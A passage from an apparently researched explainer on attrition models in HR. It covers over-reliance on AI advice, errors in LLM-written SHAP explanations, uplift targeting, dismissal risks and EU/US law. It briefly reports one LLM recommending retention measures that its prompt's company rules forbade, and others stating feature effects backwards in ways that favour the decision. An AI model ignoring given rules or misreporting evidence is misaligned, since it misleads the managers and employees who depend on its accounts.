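| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria made managers at every level less accurate, although they rated that version more highly than the plain one. Only one group improved significantly, and its result is hard to interpret. Those managers had the lowest score before they saw any explanation, even though Kalff and Simbeck had assigned them at random, so part of the gain may be a return to normal. But their final score was well above the starting scores of the other two high-knowledge groups, which suggests some real benefit.

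No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness may have contributed to the declines, but tiredness can't easily explain why the ranking criteria did more harm than the list of features. The experiment measured how well managers read a screen and did not ask them to choose an applicant.

Managers who said they knew a lot about AI scored lowest on the plain dashboard, which Kalff and Simbeck interpret as overconfidence. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on managers to judge for themselves whether they understand an explanation.

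### Following wrong advice

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) measured decisions directly in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Participants played a recruiter and judged 16 résumés against a list of criteria, which half of the applicants met. Most participants also received advice, supposedly from a colleague or an AI program, that was correct three-quarters of the time.

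In one of the five experiments, 242 HR employees classified résumés. Those without advice classified 68% correctly. Those with advice were right 71% of the time when the advice was correct and 56% when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it. Students responded in much the same way.

Three further experiments, with 791 students, added explanations. Two highlighted the words in each résumé that had supposedly mattered most to the AI. The third showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red if not. A verdict of "unsuitable" beside a row of green bars should have been easy to recognize as a mistake. Participants who saw explanations were only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate overall than those who received the same advice without them, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The bars did make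 participants more confident when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some had spotted the error, but participants' decisions in those cases were not detectably better.

Written reasons from a language model seem to have a similar effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 people short tables of facts about individuals. In one half of the study, they judged whether each person earned above a threshold, and in the other, whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

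Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came in cases where GPT-4o was wrong. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, whereas a manager may wait months to find out whether an attrition prediction was correct.

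Other experiments show how readily people accept such text. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments written by language models changed how plausible people found answers to common-sense questions, which they hardly needed advice on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made language-model advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. A manager who has seen a system make several good predictions may therefore be less careful about the next one.

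Human review may not remove a model's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. Without AI recommendations, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

### Charts and prose

SHAP software usually presents its results as a chart whose bars show how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Many readers find these charts difficult. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, one expert participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me". Another said they usually understood text better than plots.

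Prose can improve actual understanding as well as comfort. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), 68 people imagined that they worked at a bank and answered questions about a credit model, using SHAP charts for some applicants and written accounts of SHAP values for others:

| Task | With prose | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best summary of the model's reasons | 84% correct | 34% correct |
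| Predict the effect of changing two features | 65% correct | 49% correct |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% correct | 62% correct |
| Decide on the loan | 44% agreed with the model | 44% agreed with the model |

The difference on the third task could be due to chance. The last row is encouraging, because prose helped people understand the model without making them agree with it more often. GPT-4o's explanations did increase agreement in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. This may be because those texts argued for a prediction, while the credit texts described the contributions to one, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

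People also feel that they understand more when a chart comes with text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without a description by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of explanation charts. The study did not test whether participants understood the charts correctly, and the German HR managers show that people can feel better informed while understanding less.

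Higher trust is not always desirable. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared SHAP, LIME and other charts of biased models and found that better comprehension was associated with lower trust. If an attrition model penalises women, a good explanation should make a manager trust it less.

Written explanations may also make it harder to notice that a prediction is unreliable. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers and gave them forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without a written account of the SHAP values. The text did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and it seemed to make the models worse at noticing when a forecast was based on inputs unlike the training data. Because no people were tested, the result is only a reason to run the same test with managers.

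### A classifier that predicts and a language model that writes

These written accounts of SHAP values come from a hybrid system, which for attrition would work as follows:

1. A conventional classifier predicts the employee's risk of leaving.
2. SHAP divides the prediction into contributions from the features.
3. Software puts the largest contributions, the employee's record and some instructions into a prompt.
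4. A language model turns them into a paragraph.

The language model puts the SHAP values into words and plays no part in the prediction. Anyone can compare its text with the values.

Mohiuddin, Welke and colleagues (2023) built an early example, the HR decision-support system in *Retention Is All You Need*. They trained eight classifiers on the IBM data and chose XGBoost. They sent its SHAP values for an employee to an OpenAI language model, along with invented company rules, and asked for reasons and for ways to keep the employee.

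When XGBoost predicted that a 19-year-old woman would leave, the language model listed as reasons her overtime (a SHAP value of 3.01), monthly income (1.90) and four smaller factors. Its suggestions included more remote work and more stock options, although the company rules in the prompt prohibited remote work and restricted stock options for young employees. SHAP values do not contain recommendations, so the language model generated the suggestions itself, and it presented them in the same confident list format as the reasons.

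The text also did not indicate how little the classifier had learned. XGBoost classified 262 of the 294 test records correctly, while always predicting "stays" would have been correct for 255. Mohiuddin and colleagues did not report testing the system with HR staff.

### Errors in the translation

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how accurately five language models translate SHAP values. One of their four datasets comes from a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia. A random forest predicted who would leave, and in the imagined scenario the employer denied those people a promotion. Each language model then explained the decision to 100 employees, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. The table shows how often the models got each detail right:

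| Language model | Direction of the effect | Rank of the feature | Employee's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.3% | 96.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 92.3% | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 71.7% | 79.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 87.3% | 94.6% |

The two small models that ranked lowest got the direction of a feature's effect wrong about a third of the time. Across all four datasets, 86% of direction errors presented a feature that had counted in someone's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. A manager who relies on common sense is unlikely to notice them.

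Work experience is the clearest example. Having one to five years of experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every case, but GPT-4o-mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases, giving the reason that longer experience goes with commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o-mini correctly described whether the most important feature raised or lowered the risk for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

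The same model sometimes misstated facts in ways that fit the decision. In explanations to employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the employee's gender, age and health, and in 20 of 38 when it did not. Removing protected characteristics from the prompt therefore does not guarantee a fairer explanation.

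Language models also invent reasons when there are none in the SHAP values. On a dataset about school performance, the cut-off for predicting failure was only 10%, and for a third of the flagged students, all three leading features favoured passing. Two of the models presented some of these strengths as risks. An employer that sets a low cut-off for attrition could cause the same problem. The accurate explanation would be that the employee's main features lowered the score, but not enough to bring it below the cut-off.

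### Checking the prose against the numbers

An employer can catch many of these errors automatically. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a method in which a language model reads the finished text and records the rank, direction and value stated for each feature. A simple program then compares these with the SHAP table.

Suppose a language model writes this about the example employee: "Overtime is the main reason for the high risk. Two years at the company lower it slightly, because they suggest commitment. Low job satisfaction, probably due to a difficult manager, raises it." With the SHAP values calculated earlier from the invented logistic model, the check would give these results:

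| Feature | In the text | In the SHAP table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 1st, raises risk | 1st, +1.01 | Correct |
| Years at the company | 2nd, lowers risk | 3rd, +0.50 | Wrong rank and direction |
| Job satisfaction | 3rd, raises risk | 2nd, +0.51 | Wrong rank |

The wrong direction for tenure is the more serious error, because it could lead a manager to think that this employee's short service is reassuring. Swapping satisfaction and tenure hardly matters, since their contributions differ by only 0.01, although the check counts the swap as two errors. An employer could ignore swaps between nearly tied features but reject any text that gets a direction wrong.

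The check seems fairly reliable. In *How good is my story?* (2024), it flagged every text the researchers had deliberately corrupted and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct ones. But He and Martens count a value as correct if the text gives no number, so vague wording such as "a few years" would pass.

They also used the check to correct errors. They started with 100 texts by a DeepSeek model about students, patients, borrowers and football matches, chosen because they were the worst of four batches. Of these texts, 31 contained at least one error. In the most successful set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both checked and rewrote the texts. By Claude's own count, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second.

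Adding an AI editor to make the prose flow better undid most of this progress, leaving 25 or 28 faulty texts, depending on the set-up. The editor sometimes recommended reversing a feature's effect because the true effect seemed to defy common sense. An employer should therefore run the check after any editing for style.

The "difficult manager" in the example would pass the check, because the SHAP table has no row for it. He and Martens tried to detect implausible text by measuring how predictable its wording was, but the results were uninformative. It would be simpler to have a reviewer delete every cause that has no row in the table. The check also can't show whether the SHAP values themselves describe the classifier usefully.

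When a fine-tuned language model makes the prediction and then writes its own reasons, the employer can check those reasons only by running the model again, either to test it on edited records or to calculate its SHAP values.

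## What a prediction can justify: retention offers and dismissals

An explanation that passes all of these checks accounts for the model's score, which reflects patterns among past employees. It may not explain why a particular employee would leave. To prevent a resignation, a manager needs to know how a change by the employer would affect that employee's decision.

### Overtime as a symptom

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 160 will leave this year. Some teams have managers who plan badly and therefore demand a lot of overtime. People on those teams quit because of the manager, regardless of their own hours:

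| Teams | Employees | Work overtime | Will leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly managed | 200 | 160 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| Others | 800 | 120 (15%) | 80 (10%) |

The personnel records include overtime but not the quality of managers. Of the 280 people who work overtime, 76 (27%) will leave. Of the other 720, 84 (12%) will leave. A model that uses only overtime would score the two groups at 27% and 12%, and SHAP would correctly attribute the difference to overtime. If the company then bans overtime, everyone scores 12% and the model predicts about 117 departures. But the bad managers remain, so 160 people still leave.

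The same records could come from a company where overtime exhausts people until they quit, and there the ban would work. The model would be identical in both cases, so no explanation of it can tell the companies apart. A language model might write that "long hours are causing burnout", but that sentence adds no evidence unless the record contains something more, such as a survey comment.

The documentation for the SHAP software warns against this mistake. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained XGBoost to predict who would renew. The model gave higher scores to customers who reported more bugs. Reporting a bug had no effect on renewal in the simulation, and encountering one made renewal less likely, but the customers who most needed the product also used it more and reported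 more bugs. Larger discounts lowered the model's scores even though they slightly increased renewals, because they mostly went to customers who needed the product less. Similarly, an employer that gives raises mainly to people who threaten to quit could find that raises predict resignations.

Statistical adjustment can sometimes separate a cause from a symptom. Dillon and colleagues demonstrate double machine learning, which for overtime would work as follows:

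1. One model predicts each employee's overtime from the other features.
2. Another predicts from the same features whether the employee will leave.
3. The analyst checks whether the overtime that the first model failed to predict is related to the departures that the second failed to predict.

In the simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals, because the data included everything that influenced both. But it wrongly estimated a large harmful effect for discounts, because the data did not include customers' need for the product. When an important cause is missing from the data, the most reliable solution is an experiment, such as cutting overtime for a random half of the teams.

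Attrition studies often skip this step. Mohiuddin and colleagues call features such as salary and job satisfaction "causal factors" and suggest that HR staff adjust them in a what-if tool. *How to make them stay?* (2023) derives retention advice from counterfactual explanations of a model trained on past data. Gaddamwar's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) links each customer's three largest attributions to a table of retention offers. About 43% of customers on monthly contracts left, compared with 3% of those on two-year contracts, so the system would offer monthly customers a longer contract. But customers who already plan to stay are more likely to choose a long contract. Gaddamwar projects that the system would cut customer losses by 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points, but did not test this in a trial.

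A plausible remedy may not even be associated with lower risk for everyone. Two analysts at the computer company HP built an early "Flight Risk" score from two years of data on salaries, raises, job ratings and job rotations. INFORMS (2013), a professional society for operations research, reported that promotions were associated with lower risk across the company as a whole, but not in every part of it.

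### Estimating whom an offer would keep

An uplift model estimates how much an action would change a person's outcome. Let Y equal 1 if an employee stays, and write Y(1) for the outcome with a retention offer and Y(0) for the outcome without one. For employees with features x, the uplift is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

which is the chance of staying with the offer minus the chance of staying without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The employer therefore makes the offer to a random half of a pilot group and compares similar employees who did and did not receive it.

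*Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes four groups that marketers use to classify customers. They translate easily to employees:

| Group | Without an offer | With an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Sure things | Stay | Stay |
| Lost causes | Leave | Leave |
| Persuadables | Leave | Stay |
| Do-not-disturbs | Stay | Leave |

A retention offer helps the employer only if it persuades someone to stay who would otherwise leave. A high attrition score cannot identify these employees, because people who would leave even with an offer also score high. Suppose a raise would cut one employee's risk of leaving from 80% to 78% and another's from 40% to 15%. An employer that ranks people by risk would give the raise to the first employee, reducing the risk by only 2 percentage points instead of 25.

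Most of the evidence on targeting comes from studies of customers. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used two field experiments, one at a North American membership organisation that added a gift to its renewal letters and one at a Middle Eastern mobile phone company that offered extra credit by text message. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award*, choosing customers by their likely response instead of their risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk increased the losses. *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* (Grewal, 2019) explains that the two targeting rules were compared through simulations on the experimental data, and that the companies did not run them side by side.

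*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), a later study of an online subscription service, also found that customers with very low retention scores responded badly to retention messages, perhaps because they found the messages intrusive. An uplift policy that contacted 6.5% of customers had a retention rate 2.35% higher, in relative terms, than a policy that contacted everyone below a fixed score.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed an experiment that randomly assigned over 53,000 New York college students to receive either reminders to renew their financial aid or no reminders. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%. Sending them first to the students least likely to apply would have worked very poorly, and the best policy prioritised students with intermediate chances of applying. Reminding half of the students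 under that policy would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

If a reminder adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds, it raises the probability most for people who start with intermediate chances, for the same reason that overtime raised the example employee's risk by more points than a low-risk colleague's. A model based on this assumption performed better than a more flexible one, whose estimates were noisy. An employer with a few hundred staff would have even noisier estimates, and a large raise may not affect people in the same way as a text message.

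Evidence from employees is scarcer. *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach* (Rombaut and Guerry, 2020) estimated that pay and recognition improved retention on average, while training and flexible work did not. But unless the employer assigned these benefits at random, the employees who received them may have differed from those who didn't in ways the data did not record.

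Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, ran a stronger test at 157 stores of a spa chain in China. For six months, managers in two groups of stores received a weekly list of employees to talk to in private, while a third group of stores served as the control. One group's lists named employees who had reported negative emotions in surveys and so seemed more likely to quit, and the other group's lists named employees chosen at random. Attrition fell by 13.9% with the random lists and by 7.9% with the targeted ones, though the fall with targeted lists was not statistically significant.

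Wu and Liu argue that employees infer a manager's motives from whom the manager talks to. A manager who approaches only unhappy staff may seem to care mainly about results. Prompt conversations after upsetting incidents did reduce turnover, so at least some unhappy employees could still be retained. The experiment used mood surveys, not a predictive model, to judge risk, but it shows that targeting high-risk employees can be a poor use of managers' time.

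### The cost of a wrong flag

Suppose an attrition model for the company with 1,000 employees finds 70% of the 160 people who will leave and wrongly flags 15% of the 840 who will stay:

| | Would leave | Would stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 112 | 126 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 48 | 714 | 762 |

More than half of the flagged employees would have stayed. This happens because far more employees stay than leave, and the share of wrong flags rises when departures are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 were going to leave in the next few months, the same error rates would produce 161 flags, of which 147 would be wrong.

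If a flag leads to a retention offer, the employer can decide whether these errors are affordable. Ignoring anyone whom the offer drives away, it pays for itself when

p × s × L > c

where p is the share of flagged people who would leave, s is the share of those whom the offer would keep, L is the cost of losing someone and c is the cost of an offer. Here p is 112/238, or 47%. If the offer keeps a quarter of those people and each departure costs $40,000, the employer can spend up to about $4,700 per flagged employee. The 126 people flagged by mistake receive an offer they did not need.

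*Leakage-Aware LLM Augmentation for Attrition Prediction* relies on this kind of reasoning when it treats false alarms as much cheaper than missed departures. But other employees may bear the cost of retention offers. UNLEASH (2021), a publication for HR professionals, gives the example of a manager who raises the bonus of an employee at high risk of leaving at the expense of a colleague who has two children in college and needs the job for its health insurance.

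If the employer dismisses everyone the model flags, it ends the jobs of 126 people who would have stayed, just to get ahead of 112 departures. The 112 are also worse off, because they lose their income on a date they did not choose, perhaps before finding other work. So even a model that made no mistakes would not justify dismissing people who were going to leave.

Withholding a promotion or a share grant can do similar harm less visibly. In another of UNLEASH's examples, a manager assumes an employee with a high score will leave anyway and saves the share grant for a replacement. If the employee then resigns because they didn't get the grant, the prediction appears correct.

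If an employer dismisses someone the model flagged, nobody can find out whether that person would have stayed, so the model's mistakes go undetected. If the company records only that the employee "left", the next version of the model will learn from all 126 errors as though they were correct predictions. When an employee stays after a retention offer, the offer may have persuaded them, or the model may have flagged them wrongly. The employer can resolve this uncertainty by making no offer to a random group of flagged employees.

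How an employer uses a score also determines which errors it should compare between groups. In the *Leakage-Aware* study, the best model identified 42% of the women who left and 50% of the men who left. If flagged employees receive help, women who are going to leave would miss out more often than men who are, though the test included only 66 leavers, so this gap could easily be due to chance. If flagged employees lose their jobs, the more relevant figure is the share of stayers wrongly flagged, which was 2% to 3% and similar for both sexes.

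### What the employee can check

An employee who disagrees with a score may want to know whether the record is wrong, whether an irrelevant or unlawful factor counted, what would change the score, and whether colleagues received the same treatment. The explanation affects how easily they can find out:

| Question | Coefficients | SHAP values | A language model's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
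| Is the record wrong? | Anyone can recalculate the score | Show which entries counted, but someone must rerun the model | May not mention the wrong entry |
| Did an improper factor count? | List every feature used, but not what it stands in for | Show each feature's contribution to this score, with the same problem of proxies | An omission is weak evidence |
| What would change the score? | Give an exact answer | Suggest changes to test | Suggest changes to test |
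| Were colleagues treated alike? | The same formula applies to everyone | Comparable if the baseline is the same | Someone must run colleagues' records too |

Suppose the example employee stopped working overtime six months ago but the record still says "yes". With the invented logistic model, they can correct the entry and calculate that their score should be 21% instead of 52%. With a boosted-tree model, a SHAP value would show that overtime counted, but subtracting that value might not give the correct score, so the employer would have to run the model again. A language model's explanation might include only low satisfaction and short tenure, so the employee would have no reason to question the overtime entry. The employee therefore needs to see the whole record as well as the explanation.

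An entry can also be accurate but unfair. Human Resources Director's *A layoff selection score needs an explanation someone can review* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer support team whose employer ranks staff by attendance, tickets resolved and manager ratings. One employee near the bottom took protected leave during the period and handled unusually complex tickets, and two managers used different standards for their ratings. A coefficient or SHAP value would accurately show that low attendance reduced this employee's score, but only someone who knew what the attendance figure included could object to it.

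The article recommends correcting such a fault for everyone, because an exception for one person leaves the same error in colleagues' scores. It adds that treating a blank cell as zero is a decision, even when the software does it by default. Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren’t*, from a US law firm, says that human review achieves little if the manager just approves a ranking with faulty inputs. The reviewer has to understand how the ranking came about and have real authority to overrule it.

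An employer can check consistency most easily when the score comes from a formula. If a colleague has the same overtime, tenure and satisfaction but a lower score, some other feature must explain the difference, and the employer can identify it. A language model's score might instead depend on a phrase in a survey comment or on the order of the columns. Its reasons can also be inconsistent, for example if it treats three years' tenure as a risk for one person and as reassuring for another.

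Suppose the example employee confirms that the record is correct, the features are lawful and the employer has scored everyone in the same way. The employer has then established that the employee resembles people who quit, but has not given a reason to dismiss them.

### When the model answers differently the next time

A logistic regression or decision tree always gives the same score for the same record, but a language model that generates its answer by random sampling may not. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found for open-weight models, a second run on 1,000 employees would change the answer for 20 to 90 of them, although a fine-tuned model might be more stable.

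The problem is greatest for people near the cut-off. If a model predicts "leave" 60% of the time for a given record, two runs will give different results 48% of the time. An employer could also exploit the randomness by running the model several times and keeping only a "leave" result. Even if the model predicts "leave" only 20% of the time, there is a 67% chance of getting that result at least once in five runs.

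The stated reasons can change too. Suppose the model's first explanation is overtime, and the employee proves that they work none. The employer prompts the model again, and the new explanation is pay. The employee can't contest an explanation that changes after each objection, and both explanations may fail to describe what produced the original score.

An employer can reduce the problem by reading the model's probability of "yes" directly, or by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them. It should also save the record, the exact prompt, the model version and the original output, so that a reviewer examines the same prediction the manager saw. Saving the model's stated reason keeps it from changing, but that reason may still not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

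### Using a less transparent model to offer help

There is a reasonable case for using a more accurate but less transparent model to decide who gets retention help. Rudin's argument for transparent models concerns decisions that greatly affect someone's life, and an unnecessary conversation about workload does not. If a forest finds many more future leavers than a readable formula, as it did at the German agency, using the formula could leave more people without help. The manager can also ask the employee what is wrong, which will often reveal more than an explanation of the score.

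This argument assumes that employers use the score only to help employees. HR Brew's *Employee turnover is expensive* (2023) describes HR Signal, a product that scores employees from 1 to 99 on how likely they are to look for another job within 90 days. A high score prompts HR to hold a "stay interview". Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a workers' advocacy organisation, fears that employers could instead lay off the people such software flags. HR Signal's customers agree not to use it for "bias or prejudice or inequity", but its president, Andrew Spott, said, "Ultimately, we can’t control that."

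Employers have a motive for such reuse when they need to cut costs. HR Brew cites a survey in which 98% of 300 HR leaders said they would use algorithms to help reduce labour costs in the next recession. *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that about 60% of 1,342 managers said they relied on AI for decisions about their staff, including layoffs and terminations. Both surveys suggest that a manager with access to an attrition score might consult it, though neither shows that employers use these scores for dismissals.

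The closest documented case is disputed. The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool* reports that an anonymous worker accused Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, of dismissing him after his manager learned he planned to quit. The worker posted a screenshot of software that tracked visits to job sites, the number of applications sent and the résumés attached. Chinese media identified it as a product of the security company Sangfor, which later removed it from its website. In Pandaily's *Zhihu Denies Using Behavior Perception System to Monitor Employees*, Zhihu says it never installed or used the system and does not know whether the screenshot is authentic.

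Zhihu was also laying off other staff at the time, so the worker might have lost his job anyway. The case is good evidence that employers could buy such a tool, but it does not establish that any employer used it to dismiss someone. The lack of a confirmed case is only weakly reassuring, because an employee who never sees the score is unlikely to discover that it contributed to their dismissal.

An employer can limit reuse of the scores by keeping them away from the people who decide on layoffs and promotions, recording who looks at them, and deleting them once the retention programme ends. These rules have to apply before a manager sees a name. As Helen Poitevin of the research company Gartner told SHRM, an association of HR professionals, "A manager can never un-know that information." If an employer can't keep the scores out of dismissals, the case for the less transparent model fails,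 because it assumes the scores are used only to offer help, where the stakes are low.

Some retention measures need no individual scores. In *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, the chief executive of a large retail chain asked the managers of randomly chosen stores to do what they could to reduce resignations. The quit rate fell by a fifth to a quarter for nine months, and the effect returned after a reminder. Managers spent less time on customer service, though sales did not change detectably. The random conversations at the spa chain also reduced attrition, without producing a list of employees thought likely to quit that could be used in a layoff.

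## The reasons the law requires for a dismissal

In most US states, at-will employment lets a private employer dismiss someone without giving a reason, but not for an unlawful reason such as their race or their use of protected leave. Many other countries require a valid reason. Convention 158 of the International Labour Organization, which France and Spain have ratified, allows dismissal only for reasons connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, or with the operational needs of the business. A forecast that someone will resign is hard to fit under any of these.

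Under German law, an employer choosing which of several comparable employees to lay off must consider length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, with an exception for people whose skills the business particularly needs. A dismissed employee can ask how the employer made the choice. The chance of resigning is not one of the four criteria, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of an attrition score would not justify the selection.

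Newer rules on automated systems may also require an employer to disclose that it uses AI or to explain a particular decision. An employer can meet the disclosure duty with a notice that "we use AI in decisions about discharge", which gives a dismissed employee no information about their own case.

| Rule | What the employer or platform owes | Kind of duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
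| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic of a solely automated decision | Explanation | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation | Start date has passed, but its effect is unclear |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision and written reasons | Explanation | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December |
| California privacy rules | The logic of an automated decision, on request | Explanation | From 1 January 2027 |
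| California SB 947 | Human corroboration, a notice and a description of the employee's data | Mostly disclosure | From 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An account of an adverse decision and the system's role in it | Explanation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Notice that the employer uses AI | Disclosure | In force |
| State layoff notices | Whether AI or automation caused the job losses | Disclosure | In force in New York and Connecticut, from July 2027 in California |

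### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of the decision, normally within a month.

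The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated them a poor credit risk. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to show how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result.

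That suggestion describes a counterfactual. With the invented logistic model, an employer could tell the example employee, "You are recorded as working overtime. Without that entry, your estimated risk would have been 21% instead of 52%." The employer can easily calculate this from the coefficients, but sending only the coefficients would probably fail the Court's test because few employees could use them. With a forest or a language model, the employer would have to run the model again on the changed record, because a SHAP value does not give this figure.

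A language model's own account of its prediction may not meet the "actually applied" requirement. A fluent paragraph about burnout would fail it if the score depended on age. The ruling also limits how far a company can rely on trade secrets. A company that objects to disclosing information must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

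The right to this explanation depends on the decision being solely automated. If a manager studies the score, considers other evidence and has real power to reject the recommendation, Article 22 does not apply, and the employee probably can't demand the logic under Article 15 either. Human review therefore protects employees from solely automated dismissal but can also remove their right to an explanation.

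A nominal human step is not enough to avoid Article 22. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A vendor that sells attrition scores could likewise be making automated decisions if its customers routinely dismiss whoever scores highest.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these rules to people who had lost their work. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them in the UK, had asked for their data and for explanations of automated decisions. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that a specialist team reviewed each case before closing an account.

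A lower court had largely accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown that the reviewers had the knowledge and authority to make a real difference, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court described the human involvement as little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions behind the account closures.

In Ola's case, the court found that the company made automated decisions using fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, among other data. It rejected Ola's trade-secret objection and ordered the company to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decisions. Ola had to give the drivers enough information to check whether the decisions were based on correct data.

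The rulings did not decide whether any driver had committed fraud. A driver who receives the criteria can check whether the company was right, but a general statement that "our systems detected irregular activity" gives the driver nothing to check. A list of SHAP values might have met much of the court's order, provided that Ola also explained what its features measured, because a feature name like "irregularity index" would be as uninformative as the original accusation.

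### The AI Act and platform workers

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. An attrition model that an employer uses to select people for dismissal fits this category. Some models used for retention probably do too, because the category also covers decisions that affect terms of employment such as pay.

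Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system, here the employer. The decision must be based on the system's output and have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right fills much of the gap in the GDPR because the decision does not have to be solely automated, so it covers an employee whose manager gave weight to the score before deciding.

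It is unclear whether employees can already use this right. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include human oversight and the duty to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a system. Article 86 is in a different chapter and still appears to start on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponement also covers the rule that classifies employment systems as high-risk. A cautious employer would answer a request now, but an employee who sued over a refusal might lose.

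The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the employer's decision. An employer could describe the system's role without explaining the model's inner workings, for example by stating that the model ranked 200 people by risk and the manager considered only the top 20. The people who made the decision have to explain its main elements. SHAP values could help describe the system's role, but they can't show what the manager thought.

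European Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some basic statistical methods from the Act's definition of an AI system, so Article 86 might not cover a plain logistic regression, though it would cover a language model. The GDPR does not distinguish between the two types of model.

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

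EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A worker in a country that missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The directive also doesn't cover an ordinary office employee whose company uses an attrition model.

### California, Colorado and Illinois

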